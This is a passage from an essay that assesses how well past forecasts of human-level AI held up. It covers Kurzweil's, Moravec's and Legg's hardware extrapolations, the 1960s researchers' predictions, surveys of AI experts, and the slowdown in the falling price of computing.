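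The fall from 42% to 24% suggests that Kurzweil's dates get less reliable the further ahead he predicts, although the 2019 statements may also have been bolder. He forecast human-level AI in 2029 thirty years in advance. The corrected date would be 2039 if his predictions run ten years early, or 2059 if he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Neither correction is safe to apply, because his errors weren't uniform. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, such as chips made of carbon nanotubes, while his software predictions held up better. Speech recognition and live translation worked well by about 2019, which few people in 1999 would have expected from the methods then in use.

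Most of the graded predictions concern products that engineers already knew roughly how to build, so the open questions were how cheap they would get and whether people would buy them. A forecast of human-level AI also has to allow for the time needed to find a method. Chess is the nearest thing to an AI milestone in Kurzweil's record. According to another reader, he predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the human champion in 1998, and one did in 1997. The hardware trend was a good guide to that date because researchers already had a method for chess that improved steadily with faster hardware, whereas nobody had such a method for general intelligence in 1999.

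Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model deserves more trust than his judgement, because his trend-based predictions were good but he was poor at grading his own predictions. His model gives a brain-equivalent computer around 2019, and the ten years from there to human-level AI in 2029 come mostly from judgement. Their conclusion therefore supports the hardware date more than the 2029 date.

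### What Legg's forecast rested on

Legg's forecast derives from Kurzweil's. TIME reported in 2023 that Legg made it more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. If both predicted dates prove accurate, they shouldn't count as two independent successes.

Legg gave his fullest early forecast in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). For ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. In the post, his most likely year was still about 2025, his mean was 2028, and he was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. The original blog is gone, but Fernhout (2009) quoted the mode and mean in an email on 8 December 2009, so those two figures are not a later reconstruction.

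Legg began by plotting the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years. He predicted that they would reach about 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2020, which a machine first did in 2022, and 10²⁰ before 2030. A desktop computer with two good graphics cards could already reach about 10¹³ FLOPS. But he didn't compare these figures with an estimate for the brain or work out when computers would match it. He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He thought more computing power would still help, by making it easier to search for algorithms and by letting less efficient ones work.

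The rest of Legg's argument is a judgement of research progress. He thought neuroscience was revealing a sensible design for a general intelligence. The brain learns from reward by a method close to one that computer scientists already used, and the experts he asked expected to understand that system within ten years. Legg doubted that neuroscientists would explain the cortex soon enough to help, but he guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years. He named several candidates, including deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network.

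He combined these elements in a talk that October, which Wood (2009) summarised in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg made three assumptions about the early 2020s, of which only the first is a hardware extrapolation: desktop computers would reach 10¹⁵ FLOPS, researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, and they would understand reward learning in the brain fairly well. Many groups would then work on brain-like designs, and the promising ones would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster.

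His guess about the cortex has proved broadly right. Large networks that learn to generate text, images and video became the core of AI systems, and they came from machine learning. But the techniques he listed mostly fell out of use, and work on the brain's reward system contributed less than he expected.

Legg has since described his reasoning differently. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said that around 2001 he took from Kurzweil's book the idea that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make scalable algorithms more valuable, so people would probably find them. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would start to unlock AGI.

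This account describes what happened better than the 2009 post, which doesn't mention the growth of training data. Legg may well have believed it in 2001, but people tend to remember the parts of their reasoning that worked, so the 2009 post is safer evidence of what he based his forecast on. It shows that the forecast was only partly based on hardware. Exponential growth in hardware persuaded Legg to take the 2020s seriously when most researchers didn't, and much of the rest of his reasoning came from his view of algorithms and neuroscience.

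At the time, Legg's confidence drew more criticism than the date he predicted. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, commented that most people with similar knowledge would not give such a narrow range of dates, so Legg needed to explain why they disagreed. Shulman cited the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as someone who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that few people followed all of theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and trends in computing power, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that they were probably a biased sample.

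His stated uncertainty changed soon afterwards. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided no global catastrophe intervened. This left 10% for dates after 2050, whereas in 2009 he had left at most 10% for dates after 2036. Yet on 31 December 2011 he wrote that his forecast was unchanged, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. He described it as log-normal, a distribution with a long tail of late dates. The year 2028 was the mean in his blog posts but the median in the interview.

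### The "proto-AGI" claim

In his post of 31 December 2011, Legg expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, essentially all learned rather than programmed in, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. This is his most useful prediction for judging his record because it has an early deadline and a fairly clear description.

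By the end of 2019, researchers had separate systems with each of these abilities, but nobody had built one system with all of them. Neural networks recognised images and transcribed speech, OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs, and OpenAI had also trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Legg predicted that he would see a single system with all these abilities, so his prediction was not met even if, as some people have argued, a determined team could have built one in 2019.

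Gato, which DeepMind published in 2022, came much closer. A single network with one set of weights played video games, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. But it didn't process sound, and it had learned mostly by imitating recorded examples, which limited its ability to solve new problems. By 2024 the leading models handled speech, images and text together and solved many unfamiliar problems, and by 2025 developers were adapting them to control robots.

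The prediction therefore failed as stated. It was about three years early if Gato is close enough, and about five if every item on the list has to be present. That is a substantial error for an eight-year forecast, although Legg had the direction right at a time when most AI systems did only one thing. The evidence is also not fully independent of Legg, because DeepMind built Gato and he had co-founded DeepMind the year before he made the prediction.

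### From "roughly human level" to "minimal AGI"

Legg has restated his forecast several times, with small changes in both the event and the numbers.

| When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | "Roughly human level AGI" | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% between 2018 and 2036 |
| 2011 interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| December 2011 | Human-level AGI | Mode 2025, mean 2028 |
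| 2023 | A machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | "Minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 |
| November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

The last figure comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg called 65% provisional and put the chance at over 50% in any case. If "by 2028" includes 2028 itself, "before 2028" taken literally ends a year earlier, so Legg raised his estimate by more than the change from 50% to 65% suggests.

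It is hard to tell whether this is the event Legg predicted in 2009, because his post from that year doesn't define "roughly human level". The definition he gave Patel in 2023 nearly matches that of minimal AGI, and "roughly" fits a machine with typical human abilities better than one that also produces new scientific theories. On that reading, Legg has been predicting the same event all along and only later named its lower threshold. But a reader in 2009 could have taken human-level AGI to include everything people can do, even exceptional achievements, which is closer to full AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2027, Legg's gap of three to six years puts full AGI between 2030 and 2033, later than his mean but within his 2009 range.

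Legg's test became stricter as his definition became clearer. In 2023 he wanted a broad set of cognitive tests, followed by a deliberate search for ordinary tasks on which the machine fails. In the later version that The Decoder reported, teams of people with full access to the system would search for months, and it would pass only if they found no weak points. A system could meet most people's idea of human-level AI well before it passed that test.

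In 2009 Legg also predicted that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival when it came, which could seem to make the 2025 date impossible to disprove. Some people in the industry think AGI has arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced its arrival in September 2026 after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, largely agreed. Neither gave a definition or a test. The details of a test can matter a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

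Legg's forecast implies that he didn't share their view, because two months after those announcements he still gave about a one in three chance that minimal AGI would not exist before 2028. So by his own standard, the year he had considered most likely had passed without AGI.

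## What researchers predicted from their sense of progress

Researchers made forecasts from their sense of progress both in individual publications and, starting in 1972, in group surveys. The best-known individual forecasts were published before 1970. They are famous because they failed, and they make the field look more confident than it was.

### The optimists of the 1960s

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the prediction to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and no machine came close by either year.

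Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can keep jobs that machines can also do. Simon separated what machines would be technically capable of from what would make economic sense. His technical claim still reads like a forecast of human-level AI, so it seems fair to count it as a miss.

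Some of this optimism came from a theory about chess. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, early AI scientists believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, and the program that won could do little besides play chess.

The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving a range. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives roughly 1972 to 1989. In a 1962 article he gave the date as 1978, and by 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in 1994, give or take ten years, or 2004 at the latest. All of these dates were too early.

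Marvin Minsky, who later shared Simon's reputation for overconfidence, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline passed in the 1990s.

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably unreliable. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Bert Raphael, who had spent time with Darrach for the article, complained that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. The article also misspells the name of its main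 subject, the robot Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

Minsky recalled that he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it is from 1981, so his account is not conclusive either. The 1970 quotation is too doubtful to score, and the 1967 forecast already counts as a miss.

### More cautious researchers

McCarthy seems to have started out as an optimist. According to Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By the 1970s he thought that existing computers were fast enough, which Moravec disputed, but that the theory was missing. In a 1977 article he expected the necessary conceptual breakthroughs to take "five to 500 years".

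McCarthy's range runs from 1982 to 2477, so it would be hard to prove wrong. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 50 years, or 2027, but somebody else calculated that decades later. McCarthy shouldn't get credit for it, even if human-level AI arrives soon and 2027 could look like a remarkable forecast.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was also doubtful. In 1961 he suggested that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer that would be very difficult to invent. In 1963 he expected no spectacular results from simulating networks of neurons "within the next decade or two", unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He was more hopeful about hardware, and thought components small enough to build such a computer would probably exist within a decade.

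The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines working alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. He expected people and computers to work closely together until then, and said this period might last 10 years or 500. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report that the AI methods of the time had fundamental limits. Muehlhauser judged these criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, but wasn't sure he would have believed them in 1965.

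None of these three named a year for human-level AI, so a list of dated predictions would leave them out. Most early AI publications gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write one down. The surviving dated predictions probably make early researchers look more optimistic than they were.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. A collection of published forecasts contains only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were extrapolations from hardware, so the collection has no individual forecast based on judgement from those years to compare with Moravec's.

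### Yudkowsky's shrinking estimate

By 2000 people were discussing dates again, often on mailing lists about future technology. That August the writer Damien Broderick remarked that Moravec's date seemed to be slipping by a decade at a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had just helped found the Singularity Institute to build advanced AI, replied that his own estimate had moved from 2030 to 2020 to 2010, "so it all balances out" (Yudkowsky 2000, *Re: Moravec Interviewed by BBC*).

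Yudkowsky's reply was a joke, but it reflected a real change of mind. He gave no argument or definition, although the discussion was about robots with the "brainpower" of a human mind. His first prediction, 2030, can't be judged yet, but both of his revised predictions were wrong. He belonged to a circle of futurists who knew the hardware arguments well, so his original estimate may not have been purely intuitive.

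### Surveys of researchers

Surveys record researchers' judgement better than individual forecasts do because they include people who would never have published a date. But survey organisers chose different groups and asked about different events.

| Year | Respondents | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | Computers with adult human-level intelligence | Between 1992 and 2022 |
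| 2009 | 21 attendees of a conference on AGI | AI passes a Turing test | 2040 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups of AI experts | A machine can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061, or 2058 in a later analysis |
| 2019 | 296 machine learning researchers | Machines can do every, or almost every, task that people can | 2060 |
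| 2022 | 738 machine learning researchers | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
| 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| 2026 | Superforecasters on the same panel | Same as the expert panel | 2047, if before 2100 |

The AI researcher Donald Michie ran the first poll. Of the respondents, 27% expected human-level computers within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The median respondent therefore chose the 20-to-50-year period, which ended in 2022. AI Impacts records the median as 50 years, the end of that period.

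Michie's survey is the only one in the table whose dates have mostly passed. By the stricter definitions of human-level AI, 59% of the respondents named a period that was too early, and the 42% who expected a wait of more than 50 years were right. Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident the respondents were, so we can't tell how badly the 59% missed. The largest group of respondents was far more cautious than Simon or Minsky had been, even though the survey came just two years after the *Life* article.

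Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey until 2005. The medians from the next few years depended heavily on who answered. AI Impacts lists a 2005 poll of 26 technology experts with a median of 2085, and a 2006 poll at a conference marking 50 years of AI research with a median of more than 50 years away. The median from interviews with 37 people in 2011 and 2012 was 2035. AI Impacts thinks several of the groups probably included too many optimists.

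People who attend a conference on building general AI tend to think it possible fairly soon, and this was probably true of those at AGI-09. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the attendees' median dates for an AI passing the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The organisers encouraged participants who asked about the test to consider a one-hour version rather than a five-minute one, so some who didn't ask may have had an easier test in mind.

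The organisers also asked what would happen if the field received another $100 billion, though some participants saw $1 billion because of a typing error. Participants' predicted dates moved by only a few years. That much money would have bought an enormous amount of computing in 2009, so the participants probably didn't think hardware was the main thing holding AI back.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median date was 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI and 2075 for a 90% chance. One of the survey's four groups was the 100 most cited AI scientists, whose median of 2050 Muehlhauser reported. The survey's definition was easier to meet than those in most later surveys, since a machine could qualify without doing every profession or outperforming the best people.

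The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 used the same definition and form a series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how the organisers took three year-probability pairs from each respondent, fitted a continuous probability distribution to them, and combined the distributions. The published date is the year when the combined probability reaches 50%. The analyst chooses how to fit and combine the distributions, so the same answers can produce different dates.

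The wording of the question has a much larger effect. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047 when the organisers asked about machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 when they asked about machines being able to take over every *occupation*. In 2022, the corresponding dates were 2060 and 2164. An occupation is made of tasks, so researchers with a clear picture of how AI would develop should have given fairly close dates for the two questions.

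Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the 2019 survey found no significant change since 2016. Among people who answered both times, the predicted date moved from 2062 to 2076, but this group was small and the change may have been due to chance.

Sarma and colleagues point out that researchers' predicted date for human-level AI moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. An earlier report of the 2022 survey gave 2059, so the exact shift depends slightly on the analysis. The 2023 survey also gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027. It came after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which probably explains much of the shift. Researchers were responding to evidence, but such a large change in one year suggests that their earlier date had no firm basis.

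The latest panel results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026 the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) about a demanding form of AGI. To qualify, a system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

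The panellists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, assuming that this happened before 2100. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. But the median expert gave only an 80% chance that the panel would agree by 2100, so the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional dates were 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%, and interpolating between them gives an overall median of roughly 2057.

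Some forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how a report by the AI evaluator METR prompted several people to revise their forecasts in November. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, for example, now expects superintelligence by 2030. The panel hasn't answered the question since, so its medians may be out of date.

### The database of 95 predictions

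Researchers at the Singularity Institute searched the literature for predictions about AI and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used them to test whether experts predicted differently from other people. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year, using the midpoint of a range, or the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave one. If a forecaster dated only a form of AI weaker or stronger than human-level, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

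The predictions varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 26 years, and experts often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala saw no difference between experts and non-experts. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away according to 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%), or 36% of all predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

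Armstrong and Sotala rejected the popular explanation that such dates arise because people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. A date about twenty years away may instead appeal because it is close enough to make the work seem important but too distant for anyone to disprove during the forecaster's career.

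The pattern suggests that many people chose a comfortable number of years ahead instead of working out a date. It doesn't show that the later forecasts are wrong, because if people keep predicting AI in twenty years, some of them will eventually be right. Muehlhauser also warned against drawing strong conclusions from this collection, because the people who assembled it belonged to a particular social circle and might have found different forecasts outside it.

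The database also includes forecasts that compared computers with the brain, so the 26-year spread covers both kinds of forecast. It can't show that forecasts based on judgement alone are unreliable.

### Why a model might do better than judgement

Armstrong and Sotala argue against relying on judgement because people who forecast human-level AI get no practice or feedback. Experts also do better when they break a problem into parts and analyse it objectively, but many AI forecasters didn't try to. The only clear advantage Armstrong and Sotala found for AI forecasters is that people expect them to make errors.

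In the studies that favour simple models, experts say which factors matter, someone turns those factors into a formula, and the formula predicts more accurately than the experts do. A formula weights the factors the same way every time, while people may weight them differently from case to case.

Much of this evidence comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers can compare predictions with the outcomes of many patients. Nobody can test a formula for the arrival of human-level AI that way, because human-level AI hasn't arrived yet. Hardware extrapolations use good data on the price of computing, but there is no data on how long human-level AI takes to follow. They have the advantage of being easier to check than intuitions, but the research on experts can't show that their dates are more accurate.

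Armstrong and Sotala had a reason to expect models to do better than intuition, but they never divided the 95 predictions into hardware-based and intuition-based dates to compare their errors.

### Feedback from short-range forecasts

Forecasters now get some of the feedback they lacked, because they have begun to predict AI's performance a year or two ahead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored such forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open mathematics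 problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

Other short-range forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the best score was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

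Forecasters who underestimate test scores do not necessarily predict human-level AI too late. The tests mostly use problems whose answers are easy to check, and AI can improve quickly at those while remaining weak at long projects or at learning a new job. The date of human-level AI depends on the last important ability to arrive, which the tests may not measure. A forecaster could greatly underestimate scores on FrontierMath and still be right about 2047. Some forecasters have also overestimated progress, including Simon, Minsky and Good, who expected human-level AI decades too early.

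## Whether each step of the hardware argument held up

Errors in a hardware extrapolation can cancel, because overestimating the brain's computing power makes the forecast too late and overestimating how fast computing prices fall makes it too early. Kurzweil probably made both mistakes. Moravec's hardware dates have held up much better. The weakest part of his argument is the last step, from having the hardware to having the AI.

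### Brain estimates since 1999

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith compared four ways of estimating this, after consulting more than 30 experts. One method adds up the signals that neurons send each other. In a simple version from *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on roughly one signal a second, and imitating one signal takes about one FLOP, for a total of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Carlsmith's range for this method is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match the brain.

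Moravec's 1970s estimate of 10¹² is below this range. His later estimates of 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ fall within it, and so does Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶. The range is too wide to show whether Moravec or Kurzweil was closer.

Another reason to think Kurzweil's figure was too high is that he allowed 200 calculations per second for every connection in the brain. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and the vast majority are firing more slowly at any given moment.

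Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. Yudkowsky argued that a well-designed AI could use fewer operations than the brain. A chip performs billions of steps one after another each second, while a neuron performs a couple of hundred at most. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse often fails, so the brain may use many operations for work that a chip could do with few. If so, the requirement could be below Moravec's figure, but nobody knows by how much.

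An error in the brain estimate matters more when the price of computing falls slowly. Each factor of ten of error equals 3.3 doublings of price-performance, and Carlsmith's whole range spans 13.3.

| Doubling time | Shift for a tenfold error | Shift across Carlsmith's range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| 18 months | 5 years | 20 years |
| 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 33 years |
| 3.5 years | 12 years | 47 years |

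In the late 1990s, Moravec observed computing power doubling about once a year. At that rate, a hundredfold error in estimating the computing power needed for human-level AI would shift the forecast date by less than seven years. At the slower pace of the 2010s, the same error would shift it by more than twenty.

### The slowdown in price-performance

Until about 2005, each new generation of chips had smaller transistors that also ran at lower voltage, so a chip could hold more of them and switch them faster without getting hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. It ended when voltages could hardly fall any further without current leaking through transistors that were supposed to be off. Clock speeds then stalled at a few billion cycles per second, and manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead. The extra processors help only programs that can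 split their work into parts that run at the same time.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* attributes most of the slowdown in price-performance improvements to the end of Dennard scaling. It cites an analysis in which the price of computing halved only about every 3.5 years over the preceding decade.

The list prices of graphics cards, which researchers came to use for training neural networks, show a similar pace. NVIDIA's GTX 1080 cost $599 in 2016 and performed about 9 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Its RTX 5080 cost $999 in January 2025 and performed about 5.6 × 10¹³. A dollar bought 3.8 times as much computing after nearly nine years, a doubling every four and a half years, or just under four after adjusting for inflation.

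Those figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up 32 binary digits. Neural networks also work with less precise numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, which chips can process much faster. Price-performance for AI has therefore improved faster than it has for 32-bit arithmetic. But this source of growth is limited, because numbers can't shrink much below 4 bits and still be useful.

### Why MIPS and FLOPS give different answers

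Moravec stated his target as 100 million MIPS, but most current data are in FLOPS. MIPS counts instructions, which can be anything from comparing two numbers to multiplying several pairs at once. FLOPS counts only floating-point arithmetic, and a graphics card reaches its advertised figure only when thousands of numbers need the same operation at once. Neural networks run well on such hardware, but much ordinary software doesn't.

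The choice of unit can decide whether a forecast succeeded. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each running at 5 billion cycles per second and completing four instructions per cycle, executes 320,000 million instructions per second (MIPS), about 1/300 of Moravec's target. A graphics card at a similar price reaches more than half of the target if one floating-point operation (FLOP) counts as one instruction.

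FLOPS is probably a fairer measure here than MIPS. Moravec based his estimate on robot vision, which repeats the same few operations across a whole image, and graphics cards are good at that. He also used the units interchangeably. When he checked his forecasts in 2004, he treated a cluster's score on a speed benchmark as the same kind of operations per second he had used in his brain estimate. Still, choosing FLOPS favours him, and his $1,000 forecast would probably fail if measured in MIPS.

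### The dated hardware claims

The table compares each claim with 32-bit arithmetic on graphics cards, or with the usual benchmarks for supercomputers.

| Forecast | Target, in operations per second | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976–78 | 10¹² for $1 million | 1986–88 | Missed by a very wide margin |
| Moravec, 1978 | 10¹² for $10 million | About 2000 | Roughly on time |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $10 million | Before 2010 | Met by 2004, for about $6 million |
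| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $1,000 | By 2030 | Met about 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | Before 2030 | More than half way there in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $4,000 | 2019 | Too slow by a factor of several hundred |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2023 | Too slow by a factor of about 400 |
| Legg, 2009 | 10¹⁸ in the fastest supercomputer | 2020 | Met in 2022 |
| Legg, 2009 | 10¹⁵ in a desktop computer | Early 2020s | About a sixth of the target with two top graphics cards |
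| Legg, 2009 | 10²⁰ in the fastest supercomputer | Before 2030 | Not yet due |

Moravec's first claim failed badly. Cray's Y-MP supercomputer of 1988 reached under 3 × 10⁹ FLOP per second and cost far more than a million dollars. His twenty-year version was much closer. IBM's ASCI White, finished in 2000, had a peak speed of 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second and cost $110 million, or about $9 million for each 10¹² FLOP per second.

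The evidence for the claim about a $10 million machine comes from Moravec's own 2004 history. Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec reported that several supercomputers had already passed 10¹³ by the early 2000s, so *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is too late in giving 2008 as the year they reached it. IBM's Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ in 2008.

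The 1998 claim matters most because Moravec tied his later forecasts to cheap machines. If performance doubles every 3.5 years, a $1,000 graphics card would reach 10¹⁴ around the end of 2027. Including the price of the rest of the computer would delay that to about 2031, and also adjusting for inflation since 1998 would bring it back to before 2030. The RTX 5080 has already passed the target in 16-bit arithmetic.

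Moravec was partly lucky. Going from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 100 million MIPS by 2028 takes one doubling every 20 months, and ordinary processors fell far behind that pace after Dennard scaling ended. The switch to graphics cards made up most of the difference. Moravec had expected computing to keep getting cheaper, but his forecast didn't depend on which kind of chip made that happen.

Memory has also fallen behind. Moravec estimated that the brain stores 100 million megabytes, one for each MIPS of computing speed, and he expected computers to keep memory and speed in balance. The RTX 5080 nearly matches his estimate of the brain's speed, but it has only 16,000 megabytes of memory, about 6,000 times less than his estimate for the brain.

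Kurzweil's hardware claims failed because he expected price-performance to double every year and then even faster. If it doubles every 3.5 years from 2025, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in the mid-2050s. He forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand brains by 2029, which is more than 300,000 times what the 2025 card can do.

His errors will cancel out if human-level AI arrives in 2029. He thought the cheap computer would have to exist ten years before human-level AI, but it would instead come about 25 years after. With his newer brain estimate of 10¹⁴, the hardware date looks far more accurate, since a card that cost $699 in 2020 reached 3 × 10¹³. But he made that correction long after the forecast, so the improved match can't count as a success for the 1999 model.

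Legg was two years early on the 10¹⁸ supercomputer, a small error for an eleven-year forecast. Whether his next figure, 10²⁰ before 2030, has been reached depends on the precision of the arithmetic. El Capitan, which became the fastest supercomputer in late 2024, reaches about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ on the standard 64-bit benchmark, which is 55 times too slow. In 16-bit arithmetic, a data centre with 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips has a peak of about 10²⁰, and the AI company xAI built one that size in 2024. Two of the best graphics cards of 2022 together exceed his desktop target of 10¹⁵, but only in 8-bit arithmetic.

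### Running a system and training one

Supercomputers reached the bottom of Carlsmith's range in the early 2000s and the middle of it in 2008. By 2020 a Japanese machine had passed the top, running at more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. Any of the later machines could probably have run a brain-sized program, but nobody had one. Chatbots that could handle a wide range of intellectual work appeared only in 2022 and 2023.

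This rules out the simplest arrival rule for some of Moravec's forecasts. On his 1988 brain estimate, the delay between a $10 million machine and human-level AI is already at least 22 years, and the delay after a $1,000 machine is at least nine. On his 1998 estimate, the $1,000 machine is only just arriving, so it is too early to test the rule for that machine. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, read the 1998 paper as treating cheap computing as a precondition for serious research, without predicting how long the research would take.

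One reason for the delay is that a neural network takes far more computation to train than to run. *Biological Anchors* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Training it took about 10²³ FLOP on a giant cluster, but the finished model runs on a computer perhaps ten times as powerful as an ordinary desktop. Training it on such a computer would take tens to hundreds of years.

The same distinction applies to the brain. Running it takes perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and growing up takes about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's upbringing uses about 10²⁴ FLOP. The $999 graphics card of 2025 would need more than 500 years to do that much computing. An AI may need even more, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of 2025 used over 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much as a human upbringing, and few people would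 call it human-level AI.

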